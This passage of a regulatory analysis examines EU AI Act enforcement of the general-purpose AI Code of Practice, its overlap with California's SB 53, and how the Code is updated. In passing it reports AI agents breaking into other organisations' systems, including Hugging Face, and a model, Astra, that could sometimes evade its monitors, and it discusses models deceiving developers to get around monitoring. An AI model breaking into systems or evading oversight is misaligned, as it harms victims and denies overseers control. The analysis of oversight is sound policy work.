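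In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a provider more than a fine. If the company with €20 billion in turnover earned half of it from one model, and a fifth of that model's revenue came from the EU, withdrawing the model there would cost about €5.5 million a day in sales. After 110 days, the lost sales would exceed the largest possible fine.

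Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under a code of practice when setting a fine, but it doesn't guarantee a lower fine. The natural reading is that a signatory that has mostly kept its commitments deserves some leniency, since otherwise the rule would give companies little reason to sign. Knowingly ignoring a commitment could count against a company, because the commitment shows that the company knew what careful providers were expected to do.

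### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission planned to keep starting with technical compliance dialogues. It says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that these informal exchanges will continue or even intensify after 2 August 2026. It can use its formal powers where the dialogues aren't sufficient.

Formal requests followed within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them.

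Accounts also differ on who had to answer which questions. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies had to reply about safety and security. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety and security, which went to some of the developers of the most advanced models, and another that went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Most plausibly, many companies had to explain their training data and only a few had to answer detailed questions about systemic risk.

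Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them. So a company that cooperates early may avoid a formal request, at least for a while.

The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin reports that the security questions were about whether models run in environments they can't break out of, an obvious concern after the attack on Hugging Face. The safety questions did not cover how much risk a company accepts, although the Chapter leaves providers the most freedom there. The AI Office may have seen less need to ask about this, since it can already read the signatories' criteria in their Frameworks.

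The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision. For AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the same is true for models, providers didn't have to answer the first requests. Relying on this would have been risky, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Nobody has tested whether a model provider can decline a simple request. In DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Virkkunen says that every company replied.

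In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin. This seems to have been an investigation only in the everyday sense. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the Commission's requests to companies as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and on 9 November Virkkunen still described investigations as something the Commission could open.

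The Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* summarises (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is central to the safety case for a model like Astra, because OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors.

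Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). That lack of knowledge is a serious weakness in any system that relies on self-reporting, because the deadlines in Commitment 9 start only when the company learns that its model was involved.

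By late November, the Commission had announced no finding of a breach, no order under Article 93 and no fine. It is too early to conclude from this that the Commission is timid. Christoph recalls that none of its early proceedings under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year, although it opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's duties taking effect for the largest platforms.

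Staffing is a better reason for doubt. In June 2026, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. If the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 providers is right, that is about three to eight people per provider, and some of them presumably have other work. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

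Pour Demain and other groups also wrote to EU leaders in November. Uuk reports that they asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the EU must be able to check what providers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. This is a strong argument for using Article 92, because a company can answer every question honestly and still be wrong about its model, and only an evaluation is likely to reveal that.

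People other than providers can also report problems to the AI Office. Help Net Security describes an anonymous tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for firms that build on a model and suspect its provider of a breach. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, so a hospital attacked by a model's agents couldn't use it to complain that the provider had assessed the risk badly, though it could still tell the AI Office about the attack.

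### The same practice inside and outside the Code

Suppose two providers, A and B, each with a turnover of €20 billion, release models that can break into well-defended networks. Only A has signed the Chapter. Neither uses an external evaluator for cyber offence, although qualified ones are available and neither model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Instead, twelve of each provider's own staff test its model for 30 business days and report directly to the board.

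Provider A's departure from Appendix 3.5 of the Code isn't automatically a breach of the Act, because the Code is voluntary and fines under Article 101 are for infringements of the Act. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have external experts test them, but the text doesn't go that far. Article 55(1) requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing, and recital 114 refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The clear requirement to use external testers comes from the Code.

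Both providers therefore face the same legal question, which is whether their internal testing was good enough for Article 55(1). If outsiders later repeat the tests and get the same results, both have a reasonable defence. If the outsiders get into twice as many networks, both are in trouble. The differences lie in how the case would develop:

| | Provider A (signatory) | Provider B (non-signatory) |
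|---|---|---|
| How the AI Office finds out | A must explain the absence of external evaluators in its Model Report | Probably by asking B |
| What the provider must justify | This departure; it can rely on the Code for the rest | Its whole approach |
| Best argument | Its method is at least as safe, as recital (f) of the Chapter requires of alternatives | The Act allows internal testing |
| Maximum fine | €600 million | €600 million |
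| Effect of the Code on the fine | The Commission must consider A's commitments | No commitments to consider |

If A and B had both infringed the Act and the Commission was considering a fine of €100 million for each, it could reduce A's fine because A disclosed the gap and kept its other commitments. It could also refuse to reduce it because A broke the commitment that would have exposed the problem. B has no claim to a reduction, but it would struggle to argue that it didn't know about the problem, since the Code is public and any gap analysis would have identified the missing evaluators.

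The result is different if the neglected measure has no counterpart in the Act. Suppose neither provider publishes a summary of its Model Report, although publication was necessary to mitigate a risk. Article 55(1) doesn't mention publication, so B probably hasn't breached the Act. A has broken a promise, but the Commission would find it hard to fine A for that alone and could mainly respond by trusting A less and asking it more questions. This somewhat weakens Meta's objection to the Code, because the Commission can't easily punish a signatory for ignoring a measure that goes beyond the Act.

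A signatory can also follow every measure and still release a model that criminals use to shut down hospitals. The harm wouldn't prove a breach, because Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to eliminate them. But even though the provider had signed, the Commission could still ask whether the scenarios were realistic, whether the safety margin was wide enough and whether the provider had good reasons for both at the time.

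## Where the Code and California's SB 53 ask for the same work

OpenAI, Anthropic and some other signatories of the Code must also comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Code came out, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

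| | The Chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year |
| Type of risk | Systemic risk, with no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage | Catastrophic risk: death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
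| Framework | State of the art; full text goes to the AI Office | Public; the developer must comply with it |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | The developer describes how it defines them; tiers are optional |
| Going ahead | Only if the risks are acceptable | The developer describes how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding |
| Outside evaluators | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | The developer describes its approach and discloses the extent of their role |
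| Report at release | Model Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report |
| Internal use | Light tests; the risks must be acceptable | Summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| First incident report | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Publication | Summaries, if necessary | Framework and transparency report, with limited redactions |
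| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for infringing the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The model in the earlier calendar, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, falls between the two compute thresholds. For that model, its developer would have to do everything in the Chapter but nothing under SB 53. California counts later training toward its threshold, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations at first and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would be covered.

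A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about its model and report critical incidents. But the penalty clause names only large developers, so it's unclear what would happen if a smaller one doesn't comply.

### The same dangers, defined differently

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. These resemble three of the Chapter's four specified risks but are narrower.

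The ransomware attacks on hospitals in the earlier example would not meet California's definition. Each cost about €6 million, far below $1 billion, and criminals directed the model. Even an attack that killed 60 patients might not count, because the cyber category requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. A developer that tested only for autonomous attacks could cover the cyber risk in California's law but miss most of the cyber risk in the Chapter.

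Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53. The statute includes theft by false pretence, so it might cover a model that acted on its own to defraud people of more than $1 billion, but it would not cover a political consultancy's use of a model to swing an election.

### What a company can do once

A company can use much of the same technical work for both the Code and SB 53, including tests of its model's biology and hacking abilities, attempts to break its safeguards, and measures to protect the model from theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that safety frameworks, transparency and risk assessment recur in American and international rules for frontier models.

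Work that meets the Chapter's standard will usually be good enough for California, because SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe its approach and then follow it. The reverse isn't true. Under SB 53, a developer could write in its framework that its board will consider the test results but may release the model whatever they show. It would comply with that framework as long as the board considered the results, whereas the Code's Measure 4.2 would bar the release if the risks were unacceptable.

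The Chapter is also stricter than SB 53 about outside evaluators. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier Californian proposals would have required third-party audits, but the final law does not. Another firm, Freshfields, describes the EU rules as more focused on detailed compliance and submissions to the regulator.

California is stricter in other respects:

- **Keeping promises.** A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. The Commission can't fine a company for that unless the company has also infringed the AI Act.
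- **Publication.** A developer must publish its framework, not just a summary. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.
- **Whistleblowers.** METR lists whistleblower protection among the subjects of both regimes, but in the Chapter it is only an example of a healthy risk culture. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who handle the risk of critical incidents and report a serious danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

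California's rule on internal use is weaker than it looks. The developer must send summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that does few assessments has little to report. It can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. The main safeguard is that the developer's published framework must explain how it assesses these risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

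Some work counts in only one jurisdiction. Only the Chapter requires an open search for further risks, tiers for manipulation, forecasts of when models will reach the next tier, updates every six months, and a report to a regulator, normally unredacted. Only California requires regular summaries on internal use and a public justification within 30 days for each material change to the framework.

### One model under both regimes

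Suppose an American developer with a turnover of €20 billion has signed the Chapter. It trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in Europe and California on the same day.

A developer that follows both the Code and SB 53 notifies the Commission while training continues, a step California doesn't require. It writes one framework, sends the full text to the AI Office and publishes a version with a few redactions. The published version can probably also serve as the public summary under Measure 10.2 of the Code. If staff start using the model before release, the developer can also include the results of the light tests from the Code's Safety and Security Chapter in its summary for California's Office of Emergency Services.

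Before release, the company tests the model once for biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and brings in outside evaluators because the Chapter requires them. It tests separately for manipulation. It then writes a system card and a Model Report, which must contain much more information than the card. SB 53 expressly accepts a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information, such as the model's intended uses and summaries of the risk assessments.

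| Material | Can one version serve both? |
|---|---|
| Framework | Largely, with redactions in the public version |
| Test results | Yes, except for risks that only the Chapter covers |
| System card | Yes for California; only part of what the AI Office needs |
| Model Report | No, though the company can base the system card on it |
| Summary on internal use | California only, though it can reuse test results |
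| Incident report | The facts can be the same, but often only one regime requires a report |

Incident reporting is the hardest part to combine. If thieves copied the model's parameters and nobody was hurt, the company would have five days under the Code to tell the AI Office. Under SB 53 it would have nothing to report unless the thieves went on to cause a catastrophe, because the theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury.

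California's reporting rule can be stricter than the Chapter's when a model deceives the company to get around its monitoring. California requires a report within 15 days if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, even if nobody was harmed. Under the Chapter, the same event might be only a near miss, which the company doesn't have to report when it happens.

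SB 53 also avoids the dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. It applies to any model above the compute threshold, released or not, and its incident form must cover whether the incident involved internal use. But the break-in at Hugging Face still wouldn't necessarily have been reportable. Without deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, it would have been reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

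### One framework or two

According to OpenAI, its Frontier Governance Framework is both its public summary under the Code and its framework under SB 53. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU.

The document shows how the two sets of rules can be combined and where they don't match. Its definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risk follow the Chapter almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control adds California's list of crimes, and its example figures for severe harm come from SB 53. If OpenAI's staff treated those figures as a minimum, they would overlook harms that count as systemic in the EU.

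OpenAI also equates the Model Report with California's transparency report, although the two differ greatly in content. It promises to update Model Reports only for models subject to the AI Act, so it separates the two regimes where doing so reduces its duties.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said it would serve for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The announcement listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Anthropic described the framework as covering harmful manipulation too. Anthropic may have added manipulation to meet the Code, or the framework may have covered it from the start and the announcement left it out.

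OpenAI and Anthropic therefore address the two legal regimes together but keep their own safety policies separate. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The framework may also define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic similarly says its Responsible Scaling Policy reflects what the company believes best practice should be, even where that differs from legal requirements.

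These reasons are sensible, but SB 53 creates another that neither company mentions. Each breach of a company's SB 53 framework can cost up to $1 million, so a lawyer would advise keeping ambitious or experimental promises out of it. Vague promises are also hard to breach, which may help explain why OpenAI's public text is so vague about when it runs lighter tests.

The separation may not fully protect a company. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. California's attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy qualifies. The statute also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

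Google DeepMind has kept a single framework. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need to separate theirs, and finds that Google's latest version makes it easier to see how the company meets some of its legal obligations. Google evidently knew of the alternative, because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's announcement. With a single document, readers don't have to work out which of two policies governs a decision, but the company may weaken its best promises to make them legally safe.

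### Neither regime recognises the other

A company can reuse the same work for the Code and SB 53, but complying with one doesn't count as complying with the other. According to the California Legislature, the duties in SB 53 are "cumulative with any other duties", and complying with one law doesn't relieve a company of its duties under another.

SB 53's provision on equivalent rules covers only federal rules on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead of California's reporting rules. If the federal rules required a report within 10 days and the developer took 12, it would violate SB 53, even though California's own deadline is 15 days. The developer would still have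 to publish its framework and transparency reports. A report to the AI Office can't replace a report to California under this provision, however strict the EU's deadlines are.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and CSIS notes that the US government wants a federal framework to replace the patchwork of state laws. If that framework pre-empted SB 53, signatories would still have to follow the Code, but might no longer need the parts of their combined documents written for California.

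In recital (d) of the Chapter, Samwald and colleagues write that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the Chapter's provisions. A Californian statute isn't an international standard, so the recital doesn't help a company that has complied only with SB 53. It could still submit its Californian documents as evidence. If it hadn't signed the Code, it could include them in its gap analysis, but it would have to fill the gaps on manipulation, acceptable risk and external evaluation.

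International standards are a more promising link because SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate them. Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and OpenAI says the same standard informs its approach. The standard could probably support a company's case on responsibilities and internal processes, but it is much less likely to settle whether a biology test was good enough. Recital (d) is also worded cautiously, so no particular standard is certain to count.

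### Did the Code shape SB 53?

The timing and the overlap in content make it plausible that the Code influenced California's law. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill, dates the amendments that enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to 5 September 2025, eight weeks after the Code came out. Both the Code and the Act provide for a framework, capability thresholds, yearly reviews and attention to loss of control.

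SB 53's findings, however, credit a Californian working group on frontier models and say that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. They never mention the EU. The bill's listed sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. American politicians may have had reasons not to advertise a European model, so the lack of any mention of the EU doesn't rule out borrowing, but nothing in these documents shows it.

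A common source explains the similarities between the Code and SB 53 at least as well. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These frameworks already had capability thresholds and matching safeguards. METR drew its template for the Chapter partly from elements common to such policies, which suggests that the policies and the Chapter fit closely.

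The differences also make direct copying less likely. SB 53 has a higher compute threshold, uses casualty figures, and does not require developers to show that risks are acceptable or to undergo outside evaluation. California may have considered and rejected those parts of the Chapter, which would also be a kind of influence, but only drafting records or testimony from the people involved could show that.

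The evidence is better for influence in the other direction, from SB 53 to how companies carry out the Code. OpenAI included California's figures for deaths and damage in its public account of systemic risk in the EU, although neither the EU AI Act nor the Code's Safety and Security Chapter contains them.

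## How the Code is kept up to date as evaluation science advances

The Chapter requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, so a signatory's duties change when researchers develop better tests, even if nobody edits the text. SB 53, by contrast, mostly lets a developer keep using the tests it has described in its framework. Other changes to signatories' duties under the Code require guidance from the AI Office, a revised Code or technical standards that replace it.

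### Updates built into the text

A provider that assesses a new model has to use the best methods available at the time, even if they were developed after the Code was published in July 2025. For a model already on the market, Measure 7.6 gives examples of what can undermine the case for release. The fifth example covers material improvements in testing methods and developments that make earlier tests a poor guide to the model's real-world behaviour.

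A better evaluation method is most likely to matter for a model that scored just below a risk tier. It doesn't require every provider to repeat its risk assessment.

The Framework must also stay at least state of the art, so a provider may have to replace outdated risk tiers as well as tests.

These rules keep the Code current when individual tests become outdated. But nobody announces when the state of the art has changed, so two careful providers can disagree about whether it already includes a method published last month. The standard also can't improve faster than evaluation science does. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, says that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

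### Who can change what

| What changes | Who changes it | Whom the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the art | Researchers, evaluators and providers, by developing better methods | Signatories, under the text they have already signed |
| The interpretation of the rules | The AI Office, through guidance | All providers in practice, although the Court of Justice has the final say |
| The Code's text | The AI Office organises a review; companies decide whether to sign the result | Companies that sign the new version |
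| The route to a presumption of compliance | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Any provider that follows the standard |
| The threshold of 10^25 operations | The Commission | All providers |
| The Act's other rules on these models | Generally Parliament and the member states, through legislation | All providers |

Under Article 56(8) of the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge. The article sets no interval for reviews and doesn't specify who would write the new text. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for updates. Counted from the Code's publication, the first review is due by 10 July 2027. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a revision.

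A revised text would not automatically bind existing signatories. The AI Office would share it with them and invite them to sign, and any signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. The Commission doesn't explain what would happen to a company that signed the 2025 text but declined the new version. The company could argue that the 2025 text is still adequate for showing compliance. The AI Office would probably ask the company to justify each difference from the new version, much as it asks non-signatories for a gap analysis. Refusing the new text would also do little to reduce the company's testing obligations, because Article 55(1) itself requires state-of-the-art evaluation.

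Companies that signed would presumably get time to adapt. When the Code was new, the Commission said it would assume good faith and would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment.

According to *Article 56 codes of practice*, the version of the Article adopted in 2024 also allows the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. The Article doesn't explain what that phrase would mean for a company that never signed. This approval is separate from the Commission's finding that the Code is adequate.

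### Guidance in months

The AI Office can act much faster when it does not change the Code's text. On 15 July 2026, it held a workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent external evaluator, which Appendix 3.5 leaves partly open. It presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The resulting report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, came out 14 weeks later, on 21 October.

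The AI Office has called for participants in another workshop, planned for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* gives the workshop's subject as "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The questions for discussion include whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their findings.

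These workshops may influence what providers do, but their legal weight is uncertain. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. The October report gives only the Office's current views, which the Office says may change as the field develops, so a provider could dispute whether the report counts as guidance. Even formal guidance probably couldn't oblige every signatory to accept embedded evaluators, because Appendix 3.5 requires much less access.

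Martino Lena proposes a different improvement, a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers would still make these choices themselves but would have to disclose them. The AI Office could publish such a taxonomy as guidance and use it when questioning companies. Requiring every signatory to fill it in would probably mean changing the Code.

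### Harmonised standards

Standards could eventually replace the Code, but probably not soon. Freshfields notes that standards for general-purpose models have no deadline and will override codes of practice once they exist. The Future of Life Institute expects them in August 2027 or later. In *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Farrell and Emborg (2024) estimate that the process takes up to three years, and they link the Commission's decision to request standards to how well the Code works. If the Commission requested standards in early 2027, they might not arrive until 2030.

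The standards for high-risk systems show that such timetables can slip. The Commission asked for ten standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies said they would probably miss that deadline. The Commission cited this delay as one reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. By contrast, the duties on systemic risk could take effect on time, partly because the Code was ready.

If a standard covered only part of the Code's subject, such as model evaluation but not incident reporting, providers could still rely on the Code for the rest. A standard that prescribed particular tests could also fall further behind evaluation science than the Code. Providers that ran those tests would keep their presumption of compliance after the tests had become too easy, unless the Commission could rebut it. A standard that set out how to choose and validate tests would avoid most of this problem.

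### The Signatory Taskforce

Providers and the AI Office discuss the Code mainly in the Signatory Taskforce, founded on 30 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the public announcement to 2 February. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, whose members are signatories that have chosen to join.

Most signatories have joined the Signatory Taskforce, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research and may comment on draft guidance. The AI Office must convene them at least once a year, but they have met more often, and CADE counts the 17 July 2026 meeting as the fourth.

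Werner describes the Taskforce's mandate as discussing and advising. It doesn't include amending the Code, adopting a binding interpretation or deciding whether a company has complied. The AI Office can announce its own view at a Taskforce meeting, as it did on marginal-risk clauses, but it does so on its own authority. Members' comments don't replace the Office's public consultations.

The Taskforce can still be influential, because its members may shape guidance before anyone else sees a draft. Only current or prospective providers can sign the Code, so Meta could get a seat by signing, but an independent evaluator or a hospital association could not. If providers told the AI Office that a demanding test was impractical, no one present, except perhaps the Office's own staff, would have both the expertise and the independence to contradict them. Campaigners made a similar complaint about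 the providers' private workshops during the drafting.

A forum of this kind makes sense because signatories have to apply the measures and may speak more openly about failed tests when campaigners and journalists are absent. The AI Office also gets advice from elsewhere. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum, whose permanent members include the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies.

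But these bodies meet separately, so their members can't answer a provider's claim when it is made. The AI Office publishes only high-level summaries of Taskforce meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality. The Taskforce may gather views from third parties, so the AI Office could reduce the problem without changing the Code. As a modest start, it could invite two or three evaluators whenever the agenda includes testing methods.

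### A test that new models always pass

Suppose a provider still uses the 200 simulated networks from the earlier example and has added a Tier 4, which starts at 80 per cent. On 1 March 2027, at a trigger point during training, its newest model breaks into all 200.

This result measures the model's success rate on such networks precisely. If the true rate were below 98.5 per cent, the model would have less than a 5 per cent chance of breaking into every one. But the result gives almost no information about harder networks. One model with a perfect score might get into 10 per cent of well-defended hospitals and another into 70 per cent. The provider's safety margin can't be applied either, because adding 9 points to a score of 100 per cent gives a meaningless 109.

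The provider must investigate further at once, because Measure 1.2 ties the depth of later assessment to the results of light tests. Before release, it needs a harder test. If no good one exists, it can have experts use the model against well-defended systems and assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. It must also define a Tier 5, because the model has reached Tier 4 and Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier above that. Tier 5 can't be defined as a higher score on the old test.

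The provider must then consider its models already on sale. The old test could still measure an older model that broke into 84 networks, so the new model's perfect score doesn't in itself cast doubt on that result. But the provider's staff might write better software for planning attacks while building the harder test. If they rerun the old test with this software and the older model breaks into 112 networks, or 56 per cent, that model is now in Tier 3 with only Tier 2 safeguards. The provider then has to reassess it and update its Model Report within a reasonable time, and meanwhile can't keep selling it on the same terms if the risk is unacceptable.

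The AI Office could issue guidance within months saying that a test no longer counts as state of the art for models that score above, say, 90 per cent on it, and describing what evidence it will accept until a replacement exists. If it held a workshop on 1 April and took as long as it did for the evaluator report, it would publish its views on 8 July. Signatories could act sooner by sharing harder tests with one another, which the Chapter's recital on cooperation encourages.

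Some changes would require a revised Code. Guidance can explain what "state of the art" means, but it can't oblige all signatories to use the same replacement test, because the Chapter lets them choose their methods. The Code would also need new text to restore a common scale for tiers, which the drafters removed in March 2025, or to make 20 business days a minimum for testing instead of an example.

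The newer code on labelling AI-generated content suggests how long that would take. Its first draft appeared in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* dates the final text to 10 June 2026, and Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board then found it adequate. If an update also took about six months, a first draft in July 2027 would lead to a final text in January 2028, ten months after the provider's test stopped being useful, and signatories would still have to sign it.

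### A fixed cycle with emergency updates

On the day the Code came out, the Chapter's drafters published a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website recommending updates at regular intervals, such as every two years. The reviews would include independent experts but could be less thorough than the original nine months of work. In "very rare and exceptional cases", emergency updates could take effect immediately. The AI Office would give guidance throughout.

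The Commission adopted the idea of guidance and the two-year interval, at least as a minimum frequency. It did not commit to emergency updates. These would fit badly with its procedure, because a new text applies only to companies that sign it. Signatories could agree in advance to accept emergency changes, but they could still withdraw.

Providers benefit from stable rules. The company in the earlier calendar plans to release its model on 7 September 2027. If an emergency update on 23 August required another 20 business days of external testing, the company couldn't finish before 17 September, even though it had followed every rule it knew about. Companies that expected such late changes would have less reason to sign the Code.

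But leaving the text unchanged gives providers less stability than it seems to, because the state of the art changes without notice. With a scheduled revision, providers at least learn in writing what they will have to do and have time to prepare. The drafters justified the regular cycle by its predictability for providers.

Two years is still too long for rules about particular tests. OpenAI went from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to one rated Critical in about seven months. Rules about tests are better left to guidance, with the Code reserved for duties and exemptions. This works only if the AI Office notices in time that a test is no longer adequate. The drafters warned in 2025 that nobody at the Office was assigned to monitor frontier AI development, and they asked for a dedicated foresight unit.

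The Commission's existing powers reduce the need for emergency updates to the Code. If a single model proves dangerous, the Commission can use its powers under the Act without updating the Code. The scientific panel can also issue a "qualified alert", after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act (Stieffatre, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*).

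An emergency update would be most useful where the Code exempts providers from a check that has become necessary. For example, if models across the industry reached the maximum score on hacking benchmarks, providers could claim the Appendix 2 exemption for new flagship models. The AI Office could first issue guidance that such benchmarks no longer support the exemption. If signatories disputed that reading, an emergency power to suspend exemptions would restore the check, and it would disrupt providers' plans less than a power to add new duties.
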